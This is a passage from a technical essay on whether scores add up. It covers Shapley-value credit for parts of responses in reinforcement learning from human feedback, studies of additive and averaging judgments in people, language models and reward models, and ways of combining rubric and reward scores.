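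This also makes it easier to question people. According to Braziunas and Boutilier, people can compare situations on no more than five or six attributes at a time. Most questions concern a single group, with any neighbouring goods held at their reference levels. A few questions about whole situations then put the groups on a common scale.

Fishburn's test of whether goods are grouped correctly uses gambles. If each good is its own group, as in the purely additive case, a person should be indifferent between any two gambles that give her each good with the same probability. For example, a coin flip between A with the nurse and nothing gives her each good with probability one half, and so does a coin flip between A alone and the nurse alone. In the medicine table, the first gamble averages 4 and the second 2.5, and the gap of 1.5 is half the interaction. As with all utilities from gambles,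 a dislike of risk could produce or hide such a gap. For larger groups, she should be indifferent between gambles that match in the probability of every combination within each group.

### Three ways to divide the total

When goods interact, people may still want to divide the total among them, for instance to split a bill or to give credit to the parts of a response. A good's first-in value is what it adds to nothing, and its last-in value is what it adds when everything else is already there. The Shapley value is its average gain over every order in which the goods could arrive. The medicine table has six orders:

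| Order of arrival | A adds | Nurse adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, nurse, C | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| A, C, nurse | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| nurse, A, C | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| nurse, C, A | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| C, A, nurse | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| C, nurse, A | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The first-in values of A, the nurse and C are 4, 1 and 4. They sum to 9, the total gain, only because of the coincidence described earlier. The last-in values are 1, 4 and 1, which sum to 6. The Shapley values are 3, 3 and 3. Shapley values always sum to the total gain because the individual gains sum to it in every order.

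Orders aren't needed to compute the average. If there are $n$ goods and $S$ is a set of goods without $i$, the Shapley value of $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(n-1-|S|)!}{n!}\big[W(S\text{ with }i)-W(S)\big]$$

where the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the goods in $S$ arrive before $i$.

Lloyd Shapley proved that this is the only division that satisfies four axioms when having no goods scores zero. Stern and Tettenhorst state the axioms as follows. The shares sum to the total (efficiency). A good that never adds anything gets nothing (the null-player property). Two goods that add the same amount to any set containing neither of them get equal shares (symmetry). If one score is a weighted sum of two others, each good's share of it is the same weighted sum of its shares of those two (linearity).

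*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, 2020) calls part of the last axiom "additivity". That name can mislead, because the axiom is about adding two scores, such as one for comfort and one for mobility, and doesn't assume that goods add up. The shares also still depend on the scale. In the 1, 2, 4, 8 example, A and B get 2.5 and 4.5, but after taking base-2 logarithms they get 1 and 2.

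Stern and Tettenhorst also derive the Shapley value without its axioms, using the kind of fit that HodgeRank makes to inconsistent judgments. They keep A's gain on every step where A arrives and put zero on every other step. They then give each set of goods a score so that the differences between scores match these values as closely as possible. The fitted score of the full set is A's Shapley value. The fit is exact for every good only if the goods are additive, so in all other cases at least some of the shares come from an approximate fit to inconsistent values.

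The three divisions can differ widely. In Stern and Tettenhorst's glove game, one person has a left glove, two others have a right glove each, and a pair sells for 1. Everyone's first-in value is 0. The last-in values are 1 for the left glove's owner and 0 for each right glove's owner. The Shapley values are 2/3 for the left glove's owner and 1/6 for each of the others.

### Why an average is a poor guide to action

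No step in the medicine table adds 3, so the Shapley values don't predict the result of any actual addition. A doctor with an untreated patient needs A's first-in value, and a doctor considering withdrawing A from a patient with all three goods needs its last-in value. A table in which every good always adds 3 would also give Shapley values of 3, 3 and 3.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove a broader result about explaining neural networks. Any method whose shares sum to the total and satisfy linearity can fail to beat random guessing when someone uses the shares to infer how the model will behave. This includes SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values. They also find that once someone has defined the question, simply running the model repeatedly on the relevant cases can work better. For the doctor, that means scoring the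 patient with and without A.

When two goods nearly always occur together in the training data, equally accurate models can credit either one. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a proof, checked in the proof assistant Lean, that in such cases no ranking of features can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete (ranking every pair). If one model puts A above C and another puts C above A, a complete ranking must either contradict one of the models or change with the model. Averaging over orders of arrival doesn't help, because the models' scores themselves differ.

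These objections matter less when the aim is to divide a total that is already known. If three departments pay for the three goods and want to share a benefit of 9, the axioms give a reason to credit each with 3.

### Shapley values as rewards for parts of a response

In training from human feedback, *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the reward model's score for a finished response among the parts of that response, which can be tokens, phrases or sentences. It treats these parts as goods. To score a subset of them, it keeps those parts in their original places, fills the gaps with blank spaces and runs the reward model. It then gives each part's approximate Shapley value as a reward when the part is complete.

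In one example, the model continues a film review that begins "While some scenes were". The words "disturbing to sit through" get negative credit, while "powerful" gets +2.2 and "moving" gets +4.0. The earlier method based on the reward model's attention weights can't easily give negative credit. In this example, it gave much of the credit to the final full stop.

A response with 20 parts has more than a million subsets, so Cao and colleagues approximate each part's value. They arrange the parts in nested groups and, when valuing one part, include or exclude other groups as whole blocks. The number of scores they need then grows only with the square of the number of parts. Even so, 1,000 training steps on summaries took 48 GPU-hours when the parts were tokens and 7 when they were phrases, for similar rewards.

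They trained three models and averaged the reward-model score on test prompts over five runs:

| Task | All credit at the end | Credit spread evenly | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Following instructions | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

Spreading the score evenly also rewards the model at every token, so the last two columns suggest that the placement of credit matters as well as its frequency. Other language models, acting as judges, preferred SCAR's summaries to those from ordinary training 61.2% of the time, and its replies to instructions 56.3% of the time. Against the attention method, the figures were 60.3% and 54.9%. These advantages are smaller than the jump from 1.60 to 4.35 might suggest. Cao and colleagues didn't compare SCAR with the simpler method of crediting each token with the change in score,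 as RED does.

They prove that SCAR leaves the best policy unchanged, since the Shapley values of a response sum to its final score. The proof concerns only totals, and a problem remains in how the model learns from the separate rewards. A part's Shapley value depends on what comes after it. Suppose a response is built from the goods in the medicine table and begins with A. Adding the nurse next brings the total to 8, while adding C brings it to 5, so the nurse is the better choice by 3. But the Shapley value of the second part is

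$$\tfrac12\big[1+(8-4)\big]=2.5\quad\text{for the nurse, and}\quad \tfrac12\big[4+(5-4)\big]=2.5\quad\text{for C}$$

A gets all the credit for the nurse's advantage, since A's share is 5.5 in the response with the nurse and 2.5 in the other. PPO, the training algorithm in these experiments, credits each choice with the rewards that arrive from then on, so it would credit the nurse and C equally. Using the differences between successive scores would give the nurse 4 and C 1. In two of their tasks, Cao and colleagues kept 20% of the final score at the end of the response, which would put the nurse 0.6 ahead, but they kept none of it for summaries. The results show that training can work well despite this flaw, but not how much better it would work without it.

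The SCAR paper acknowledges that its method also assumes a reward model can meaningfully score a text full of gaps. *Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization* (Nath, Bagheri Garakani and colleagues, 2026) argues that standard reward models trained on preferences don't meet this condition. It applies a similar method mainly to product searches, where a fragment of a query is still a usable query. In one example, adding "coats" to the two phrases before it raises search quality from 0.50 to 0.72. The average of such gains for "coats" is 0.26.

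Their method scores only runs of neighbouring phrases, so it never scores a query with a phrase missing from the middle. As a result, the shares needn't sum to the total. If A, the nurse and C were three phrases in that order, their average gains would be 4, 3 and 4, which sum to 11. The method therefore uses the shares only as proportions for dividing the whole response's credit.

On a set of shopping queries, a model with 7 billion parameters reached a search quality of 0.522 with this method and 0.418 when every token got equal credit. On fashion searches, the figures were 0.436 and 0.379. The original Shapley value requires including sets of phrases with gaps between them. When Nath and colleagues allowed such sets, search quality in their test fell to 0.113, compared with 0.782 for the best setting without gaps.

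## Tests of additivity in people, language models and reward models

Psychologists tested whether people's judgments are additive long before anyone trained a reward model. Many of their experiments ask people to judge a stranger from a few adjectives or deeds. The main alternative to adding is averaging, where a mildly good item can lower the rating of an otherwise excellent set.

### Adding and averaging in people's judgments

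Suppose people rate how likable a stranger is from −100 to 100, where 0 is neutral. If they add, each adjective changes the rating by a fixed amount. If they average, the rating is

$$\frac{w_0s_0+w_1s_1+\dots+w_ns_n}{w_0+w_1+\dots+w_n}$$

where $s_1,\dots,s_n$ are the values of the adjectives and the $w$'s are weights. Birnbaum (1974) describes $s_0$ as the impression a person would have without any information. If $s_0$ is 0 and all the weights are equal, the two rules give these ratings:

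| Description | Adding | Averaging |
|---|---|---|
| one very favourable adjective (40) | 40 | 20 |
| two very favourable adjectives (40, 40) | 80 | 27 |
| one very favourable, one mildly favourable (40, 10) | 50 | 17 |

Adding and averaging both predict that a second very favourable adjective raises a person's rating, but only averaging predicts that a mildly favourable one can lower it. In 1965, the psychologist Norman Anderson found that mildly favourable adjectives did lower the rating of a person already described in very favourable terms. *Averaging processes in ratings and choices based on numerical information* (1974) reports a similar result for grocery stores. People rated stores from samples of price information, and neutral information made both good and bad ratings less extreme, whereas adding predicts that it would have no effect.

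If people judge a reply by averaging the values of its parts, a mildly kind remark raises their rating of a poor reply and lowers their rating of an excellent one. A reward model trained on their judgments could learn to penalize the remark in replies that are otherwise the best.

Whether people add or average can also depend on the question. In *Adding and Averaging Effects in Impression Formation*, people judged economic status from sets of incomes. Sets with larger sums tended to get higher ratings when the incomes belonged to one person or one family, while sets with larger averages did when the same incomes belonged to different members of a group. Likewise, people may give an average when asked how good a conversation was and something closer to a sum when asked how much good it did.

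If every description has the same number of items, averaging with constant weights looks just like adding, because it only divides every total by the same number. Under both rules, how much the rating changes when one item replaces another doesn't depend on the other items.

People's judgments often fail even this test. Birnbaum (1972), in *Morality Judgments*, asked people to rate pairs of bad deeds, such as pocketing a waitress's tip and poisoning a neighbour's dog. The ratings depended on how far apart the two deeds were as well as on their average. A model that included this distance explained more than half of the variance that additive models had left unexplained. Riskey and Birnbaum (1974) mixed good deeds with bad ones. According to *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the worst deed dominated people's judgments, and good deeds only partly made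 up for it.

In judgments of personality, a given adjective tends to make more difference alongside a favourable adjective than alongside an unfavourable one. The more popular explanation is that people give unfavourable information more weight. Another possible explanation is that people combine the adjectives additively but use the rating scale unevenly. For instance, they might be reluctant to give ratings near the ends. Mellers, Richardson and Birnbaum (1992) report that proper tests don't support this explanation.

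### Payments for the parts and for the whole

Valuation surveys ask people how much they would pay for things that nobody sells, such as cleaner water in a lake. The amounts people state for the parts of a programme often add up to more than the amount they state for the whole. For example, people might offer \$40 to clean each of two lakes on its own but only \$50 to clean both.

One reply is that these answers can be consistent. A second clean lake is worth less to someone who can already swim in the first (a substitution effect), and someone who has paid for the first has less money left for the second (an income effect). Ordinary economic theory allows both effects, so the separate payments don't have to sum to the payment for the whole.

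A better survey would test path independence instead of additivity. It would ask what the person would pay to clean the second lake when the first is already clean and she has already paid for it. If she would pay \$10, her answers are consistent, since 40 + 10 = 50. If she would still pay \$35, valuing the lakes in sequence gives \$75, while valuing them together gives \$50. Substitution can't explain that difference, because her second answer already takes the first lake into account.

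If the interviewer describes the first lake as clean without mentioning paying for it, an income effect could still explain some of the gap. But \$40 is less than a thousandth of an income of \$60,000, so it would be surprising if having that much less to spend lowered the value of the second lake from \$35 to \$10. The income effect is a better explanation when the payments are large or when people have a small fixed budget in mind for such causes.

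### How language models judge people with two deeds

Zhang and colleagues built the Moral Composition Arena to test whether language models' judgments of a person follow from their judgments of the person's separate acts. They collected 229 descriptions of acts in five categories from moral psychology: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A language model labelled each act as an extreme wrong (−2), a minor wrong (−1), neutral (0), a minor virtue (+1) or an extreme virtue (+2). Three people also labelled the acts independently, and their median label matched the model's for 207 of the acts.

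Ten models then chose the morally better of two people, each described by a single act. Next, the researchers took one act for each heading and each non-neutral level, 20 in all, and formed the 160 possible pairs of acts from different headings. The models compared people described by these pairs, which the researchers call profiles. In one profile, a person rescues a stranger and a baby from a burning car and secretly has drinks during work hours. In another, a person enforces a rule and gives a homeless person a spare sandwich. The models made 29,134 choices across both stages.

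The researchers turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system developed for chess. Every item starts at 1,000. Before each comparison, the formula for the expected chance that $i$ beats $j$ is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}}$$

where $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the current ratings. If $i$ wins, its rating rises by $32(1-p)$ and $j$'s falls by the same amount, so the winner gains 16 points when the two ratings are equal. The formula is the Bradley-Terry curve in different units, with one Bradley-Terry unit equal to about 174 Elo points. But each act had only about 15 comparisons and each profile had exactly 15, so the ratings also depend on the number and order of the comparisons.

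On average across the models, the sum of the two acts' ratings explained 73% of the variance in the profiles' ratings. This isn't strong evidence that the models add, because the sum would explain about as much variance under other rules. For example, a judge might rate each person only by their worse act. If acts are worth −2, −1, 1 or 2 and all 16 ordered pairs are equally common, the sum of the two acts explains 72% of the variance in that judge's ratings. Zhang and colleagues, citing Birnbaum's 1972 work, make the same general point that the sum will be a good predictor under any rule in which every act counts.

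They also measured how steeply the profile ratings rise with the summed act ratings. If both sets of ratings were on the same scale and the acts added up, the slope would be 1. The models' average slope was 0.862. To find out how much of the shortfall came from the method, they simulated a judge that always chose the profile with the higher sum and ran it through the same two stages. Its average slope was 0.973, and correcting for the method's effect raised the models' slope to 0.889.

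A slope below 1 can be consistent with additivity. If every act adds 0.889 times its own rating, each act still adds the same amount whichever other acts accompany it. Zhang and colleagues also caution that the simulated judge's choices depend only on the order of the sums. The corrected slope therefore describes the relation between two sets of Elo ratings and can't show how much weight a model gives to each act.

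### The premium for an extreme virtue

The researchers' main evidence against adding comes from two groups of profiles with nearly equal sums:

| Profile | Average summed rating of the acts | Average rating of the profile |
|---|---|---|
| extreme virtue and minor wrong | 2,119.0 | 1,098.4 |
| two minor virtues | 2,120.1 | 1,063.4 |

The profiles with an extreme virtue led by 35 points (95% interval 24.5 to 43.0) and were ahead in all ten models. By the Elo formula, a 35-point lead means winning about 55% of direct comparisons. At the other end of the scale, profiles with two minor wrongs outranked those with an extreme wrong and a minor virtue, although the sums in the two groups were less closely matched.

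Zhang and colleagues checked whether the lead came from their method. The lead was 35.4 points when they let the profile ratings follow a flexible curve in the summed ratings, 40.1 when they compared only profiles whose sums differed by at most 20 points, and 36.9 when they regrouped the profiles by the human labels. Some acts had won or lost every comparison in the first stage, so their ratings could have understated how extreme they were, but dropping the profiles with those acts raised the lead to 42.6. All four estimates were positive in every model.

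The intervals reflect noise in the models' choices but not the selection of the 20 acts. Each heading and level has only one act, and some are odd examples. The minor virtue for sanctity, for example, is a healthcare worker volunteering to treat highly contagious patients during a deadly epidemic. Another set of acts might give a noticeably different premium.

Even if the premium holds for other acts, it doesn't show that the amount an act adds depends on its company. Suppose every extreme virtue adds 35 points more to a profile than its separate rating implies, always the same 35. The profiles with an extreme virtue would lead by 35 points, and the scores would still be additive. The flexible curve doesn't rule this out, because it bends the total instead of changing the value of each act. To find an interaction, one would have to compare the same replacement in two settings:

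$$[W(+2,-1)-W(+1,-1)]-[W(+2,+1)-W(+1,+1)]$$

The first bracket is the gain from replacing a minor virtue with an extreme one for a person who has also done a minor wrong. The second is the same gain for a person who has also done something mildly good. The Arena's data would allow a full test of additivity, which would give each of the 20 acts whatever value fits best and check whether sums of those values reproduce all 160 profile ratings to within the noise. So the premium is evidence that adding up ratings of single acts is a poor way to predict how people are judged, but it doesn't show whether adding up some other set of values would work better.

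The Arena also can't distinguish adding from averaging, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Every profile has two acts, so the average is always half the sum and puts the profiles in the same order. The slope doesn't help, because the gaps between ratings also depend on how noisy the choices are. A test would have to compare people with different numbers of acts. If one person has rescued a baby and another has rescued a baby and given away a sandwich, adding ranks the second person higher, while averaging ranks the first higher.

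In a separate study, 25 people judged ten of the contrasts. Five paired a profile with one that had a much lower sum, such as two extreme virtues against two minor ones. In these, 91% of people's choices were for the profile that the models rated higher. The other five set an extreme virtue with a minor wrong against two minor virtues. The models all rated the first profile higher, but people chose it only 62% of the time, with an interval of 49% to 76%. A majority chose it in each of the five contrasts, though the smallest margin was 14 votes to 11.

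The models may look more unanimous than they are. Each person made one choice per contrast, whereas each model's choice is the profile with the higher rating after 15 comparisons, which averages out some of the noise. But the models do agree on more than single acts, since the parts of their profile ratings that the summed act ratings don't predict have an average correlation of 0.565 between models.

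### Instructions that interfere with each other

Yamamoto and Kuroki (2026), in *PRISM*, tested additivity in a language-model judge with all four combinations needed to measure an interaction. Their main aim was to correct a judge's scores. They asked the judge to give an attribute more or less weight than usual, measured how the score changed, and used these changes to predict human ratings. In one experiment they gave two such instructions at once, such as more weight to length and less to formality, and covered all 15 pairs of six attributes. The judge, JEV, scored 16 summaries of each of 100 news articles.

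Let $s_{+-}$ be the score when the judge gives the first attribute more weight and the second less, and so on. The main effect of the first instruction and the interaction are

$$M=\frac{s_{++}+s_{+-}-s_{-+}-s_{--}}{4},\qquad I=\frac{s_{++}-s_{+-}-s_{-+}+s_{--}}{4}$$

If the instructions were additive, $I$ would be zero. Its typical size was 0.34 times that of the main effects with ordinary wording, and 0.30 times with milder wording ("slightly more"). Changing the first instruction from "less" to "more" moves the score by $2(M+I)$ when the second says "more" and by $2(M-I)$ when it says "less", so at a ratio of 0.34 one change is about twice as large as the other. With ordinary wording, the paired instructions also had only 63% of their separate effects, measured along the direction of those effects.

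Noise could have produced a false interaction, because squaring a random error always gives a positive number. Yamamoto and Kuroki avoided this by running the experiment twice and multiplying each result from the first run by the matching result from the second. If the errors in the two runs are independent, their product averages zero, so only effects that appear in both runs contribute to the estimate.

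They also tested neutral instructions, such as telling the judge to take its time. These changed the scores about as much as repeating the request did, but the changes correlated at 0.38 between runs, so they weren't entirely random. Adding any sentence to a prompt can have a small consistent effect, so repeating a request is not always a sufficient baseline.

These results concern instructions, and don't show that a summary's length and formality interact in its score. Yamamoto and Kuroki point out that the judge might combine two requests about weights in an unexpected way, or that the score might depend nonlinearly on the weights.

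Another of their experiments shows that position bias can also be non-additive. When JEV scored all 16 summaries of an article in one request, the order of the summaries affected the scores. A fixed bonus or penalty for each position explained only 2.7% of the resulting variation, while 93% depended on which summary was in which position. Subtracting a fixed amount for each position would therefore have corrected very little.

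### When the form of the reward decides the answer

A test of additivity is informative only if the fitted score could turn out to be either additive or non-additive. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rusu, Praturu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty. The researchers applied inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, to 26 recorded walks through a ceramics gallery with 13 exhibits. The reward at each point depended on 15 features: the visitor's distance from each exhibit and position in the room.

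To test for interactions between two exhibits, they held the other features at their medians and varied the distances from those two. This gave a table of rewards, with one distance along the rows and the other along the columns. They fitted the best sum of a row effect and a column effect and examined the remainder, which would be zero if the two distances contributed independently. They also summarized each pair of exhibits with the usual interaction formula, using 0.9 and 0.1 as the two levels of each distance.

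A linear reward showed no interaction, and neither did one based on ordinary squared distance. Neither could have shown any. If $\phi_k$ is a feature and $\theta_k$ its learned parameter, these rewards are

$$\sum_k\theta_k\phi_k\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\tfrac12\sum_k(\phi_k-\theta_k)^2$$

and each term contains only one feature, so both are additive whatever the visitors do. The researchers' preferred reward uses distance in hyperbolic space, a curved geometry. Its formula takes a square root and an inverse hyperbolic cosine of expressions that contain all the features, so it produces interactions almost automatically.

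Rusu and colleagues therefore looked for separate evidence that the interactions were real. For each of the 78 pairs of exhibits, they measured whether visitors who came close to one also tended to come close to the other. This measure correlated at 0.52 with the fitted interactions in their best hyperbolic model. The 78 pairs involve only 13 exhibits, so they aren't independent, and an ordinary significance test gave a p-value that was far too low, about one in a million. Shuffling the exhibits' labels 10,000 times gave a p-value of 0.0026. Allowing for the physical distance between exhibits made little difference.

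However, visitors can approach the same two exhibits without the exhibits' values interacting. If some people like blue pottery and two exhibits contain it, those people will visit both even if each exhibit is worth the same to them with or without the other. The 78 fitted interactions also come largely from the same walks as the measure of joint visits, and the model produces all of them from only 15 parameters. The hyperbolic reward predicted held-out walks better than the alternatives, which is some reason to prefer it, but there were only four of these walks.

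### Ratings of feelings and the sum of small gains

Adding scores can also go wrong with different amounts of the same good. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked language models how happy or unhappy they would be to win or lose sums from £0.20 to £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. They treat the answers as reports that a model produces when asked, and not as evidence that models feel anything. For gains, they fitted curves of the form

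$$\text{rating}=\beta x^{\rho}$$

where $x$ is the amount, and they fitted similar curves for losses. When $\rho=1$, twice the money gets twice the rating. When the models rated each outcome in a separate prompt, $\rho$ was between 0.01 and 0.37 for nine models that had been trained to follow instructions.

Exponents that small make sums of separate ratings very misleading. At $\rho=0.2$, winning £10 gets a rating only 1.6 times that of winning £1, because $10^{0.2}\approx1.6$, so ten separate ratings of £1 sum to about 6.3 times the rating of £10. A bounded scale can also make sums misleading. Gemini 3 Flash gave gains of £2 or less an average of 76% of the maximum rating, so the ratings of two such gains would sum to more than the maximum.

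The curve depended heavily on how the researchers asked for the ratings. In more detailed tests of two of the models, the average exponents rose to between 0.34 and 0.56 when the models could see their earlier ratings, and to between 0.87 and 0.98 when they rated all the outcomes in one list. At 0.98, ten ratings of £1 sum to only 1.05 times the rating of £10. The list may lead a model to spread its numbers evenly over the scale, but the curves were also straighter when the models saw their earlier ratings and still rated one outcome at a time, as in the original format.

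Separate ratings of gains and losses didn't cancel either. For eight of the nine models, the fitted scale $\beta$ was larger for gains than for losses. Gemini 3 Flash rated large gains at about 100% of the maximum and large losses at about 51% of the minimum. Adding the two would suggest that winning and then losing the same large sum leaves the model much happier, though it has no more money than before. This asymmetry largely disappeared when models chose between gambles, and their ratings didn't reliably explain their choices better than the amounts of money did.

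Marks and Vollberg never asked for a rating of two outcomes together, so their results don't test additivity across goods. The results do show how poorly ratings of small amounts can predict ratings of large ones, but additivity across goods allows diminishing returns within each good.

### Exchange rates without combinations

The exchange rates that Mazeika and colleagues report may also seem to show that language models add up goods. They offered models outcomes such as a certain number of lives saved in one country, fitted a utility to each outcome, and then drew a curve through the utilities for each good $X$:

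$$U_X(N)=a_X\ln N+b_X$$

where $N$ is the quantity. They report that this curve often fits very well. To find how much of good $Y$ matches $N$ units of $X$, set the two utilities equal and solve for the quantity $M$:

$$M=\exp\!\left(\frac{a_X\ln N+b_X-b_Y}{a_Y}\right)$$

For GPT-4o, this kind of calculation implies that about ten lives in the United States are worth one in Japan.

Two goods generally don't have a single exchange rate. Suppose $U_X(N)=\ln N+2$ and $U_Y(M)=2\ln M+1$. One unit of $X$ matches 1.65 units of $Y$, but 100 units of $X$ match only 16.5, so each unit of $X$ is worth a tenth as much $Y$ at the larger quantity. The rate is the same at every quantity only if $a_X=a_Y$. With a logarithmic curve, going from one life saved to two also raises the score by as much as going from 100 to 200, so lives don't all add equally to the score.

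None of these outcomes contains two different goods. The interaction formula requires the score of A and B together, but the exchange rate uses only their separate scores. In the medicine table, A and C each score 4 alone, so their exchange rate is one to one. That rate doesn't show that A adds 7 when combined with the nurse and only 1 when combined with C.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models treat gambles as expected-utility theory requires. If a lottery $L$ gives outcome $o$ with probability $p_o$, its utility should be

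$$U(L)=\sum_o p_o\,U(o)$$

One study fitted utilities to lotteries and to their outcomes, then compared each lottery's utility with the expected utility of its outcomes. The average gap was smaller in more capable models. The same trend appeared when the models had to estimate the probabilities themselves, such as the chance that a candidate would win a future election.

The formula adds the utilities of outcomes that exclude one another. If someone flips a coin between a car and a holiday, she gets only one of them. The average of their utilities doesn't measure the utility of having both, which depends on whether, for example, she could drive the car to her holiday or couldn't afford the petrol. A judge who values the medicines and the nurse exactly as in the table could therefore satisfy the formula perfectly. The result is better evidence about scale, since it suggests that utilities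 fitted to choices between sure outcomes can also be averaged to value gambles. A lottery can test additivity only if some of its prizes are combinations, as in Fishburn's comparison of a coin flip between both goods and neither with a coin flip between one good and the other.

### How to test whether a score is additive

A sound test starts with a factorial design, which includes every combination of the goods. *Multiattribute judgment* (Birnbaum, 2021) shows how to do this with people. Participants judged how likely they would be to accept a new COVID-19 vaccine, given its price, risks and effectiveness. They saw each attribute alone, each pair, and all three together. Varying the number of attributes made it possible to distinguish adding from averaging. The results ruled out both adding and averaging with constant weights. A better model gave extra weight to the attribute with the lowest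 value.

One could test a reward model on eight versions of a reply, one for each combination of including or omitting a correct answer, a kind remark and an offer of further help. All eight should answer the same prompt, so that the arbitrary constant attached to the prompt cancels in every interaction. A person should check each version. Relying on Reber and colleagues' double rewrite instead would assume part of what is being tested, because it removes a rewriter's unwanted changes only if their effect adds to the feature's effect.

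The test needs to cover several contexts. Suppose a kind remark and a correct answer have an interaction of +0.5 for users in distress and −0.5 for users in a hurry. With equal numbers of both, the average interaction is zero, so reporting only the average would make the score look additive even though it isn't for either group. The contexts should also include situations that are already very good or very bad, where averaging and limits on the scale have the most effect.

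If an interaction appears, the next step is to check whether it comes from the reward model's scale. Suppose the kind remark adds 2 to the score of a wrong answer and 1 to that of a correct one. A change of scale could make those gains equal, so judges should also say which improvement is larger, or how much they would pay for each. If they judge the improvements equal, the interaction comes from the scale. This check is unnecessary if the remark raises the score of a wrong answer and lowers that of a correct one, since rescaling can't remove that interaction.

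An interaction also needs more data than a single gain because it combines four scores. If each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the interaction's error has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{4\times0.25}=1$. Reducing it to 0.15 takes about 45 independent scores for each combination. A deterministic reward model would give the same score all 45 times if it were run on the same text, so the replies have to vary in wording and topic. Neutral edits, such as paraphrases, show how large the interaction can be when only the wording changes.

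Finally, the researchers can run simulated judges through the whole procedure, as Zhang and colleagues did with their additive one. If the test finds interactions in a judge that only adds, the procedure is creating them. A second simulated judge with a known interaction shows whether the test can detect one of that size. Few real scores will be exactly additive, so the useful result is the size of the interaction relative to the gains. An interaction of 0.1 can reverse the choice between replies whose scores differ by 0.05 but hardly matters when they differ by 2.

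## Adding up the scores of several criteria

Developers often make a reward additive by design: they score a response separately on criteria such as accuracy and safety, then add up the results. When no program can check an answer, the criteria usually come from a rubric, which is a checklist that an expert or a language model writes for the task. A language-model judge then decides which items the response meets. If $s_i$ is 1 when the response meets criterion $i$ and 0 when it doesn't, and $w_i$ is that criterion's weight, the usual reward is

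$$R=\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

with negative weights for things the response should avoid. For example, *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3.

### How easy criteria pay for an essential one

A weighted sum allows compensation, meaning that success on easy criteria can make up for failure on an essential one. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain has one essential criterion, telling the patient to call an ambulance, and four optional ones, such as reminding her to rest. With the weights above, a response that only tells her to call an ambulance scores 1.0/2.2, or 45%. A response that meets the four optional criteria but never mentions an ambulance scores 1.2/2.2, or 55%.

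A larger weight on the ambulance would fix this case, but rubric writers don't always put the most weight on what matters most. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared the weights in 48 expert-written rubrics with a panel's views on which criteria were essential. In 10 of the rubrics, the less essential criteria tended to have the larger weights. The panel consisted of expert personas played by GPT-5.5, so some of these mismatches may be the panel's mistakes. The paper also proposes measuring compensation by the largest share of the score that a response can keep after failing one core criterion and meeting all the others. In the chest pain rubric, that share is 55%.

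### A sum that stands for meeting every criterion

The same problem arises when each criterion has its own Bradley-Terry reward model and developers add the raw scores. Suppose judges compare two responses with a reference response that is good enough. For helpfulness, they prefer response A to the reference 99% of the time, but for harmlessness only 50% of the time. They prefer response B 90% of the time on both. If we measure each score from the reference, it equals the log-odds of these probabilities:

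| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of beating the reference | 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.9 and 0.9 |
| Sum of raw scores | 4.60 | 4.39 |
| Chance of beating it on both | 0.495 | 0.81 |

The raw sum favours A, although B is much more likely to be good in both respects.

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal et al., 2024) derives a transformation that makes the sum agree with the last row. A response counts as good on a criterion if a judge would prefer it to the reference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a response is good is $\sigma(r-r^{\text{ref}})$, where $r$ and $r^{\text{ref}}$ are the scores of the response and the reference. Subtracting the reference's score also removes the arbitrary constant attached to each prompt.

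Their goal is a policy that writes like the original model $\pi_0$ but favours responses that are likely to be good:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,P(\text{good}\mid x,y)^{1/\gamma}$$

where a smaller $\gamma$ favours them more strongly. Training usually maximizes the average reward $u$ minus $\gamma$ times a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best policy for that objective is known to be

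$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{u(x,y)/\gamma}$$

The two policies are the same if $u=\ln P(\text{good}\mid x,y)$, which gives the log-sigmoid reward $u=\ln\sigma(r-r^{\text{ref}})$.

With several criteria, the goal is for the response to be good on all of them. If the judgments on different criteria are independent, the chance of this is the product of the separate chances, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

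$$u(x,y)=\sum_i \ln\sigma\big(r_i(x,y)-r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

The totals are now −0.70 for A and −0.21 for B. At $\gamma=1$, training on the raw sum would multiply the odds of A over B by 1.22, while training on the transformed sum would multiply the odds of B over A by 1.64.

The transformation limits compensation but doesn't remove it. Each term is at most zero, so A's chance of being good on both criteria can't exceed 0.5, however helpful A becomes. Improvements to an already excellent response also have little effect. Raising a probability from 0.99 to 0.999 makes a response about ten times as likely under the raw score, but only 1.01 times as likely under the transformed one.

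Wang and colleagues assume that judgments of the same response to the same prompt on different criteria are independent. They don't need to assume that helpful responses in general are as harmless as unhelpful ones. The independence assumption fails if, for instance, lenient judges approve of a response on both criteria and strict judges on neither. This doesn't affect the ranking in the example, because B's chance of being good on both is at least 0.8 and A's is at most 0.5, however the judgments are related. The assumption matters more for long rubrics. If a response has a 0.9 chance of meeting each of ten criteria, its chance of meeting them all is 0.35 if the criteria are independent, but 0.9 if they all restate one requirement.

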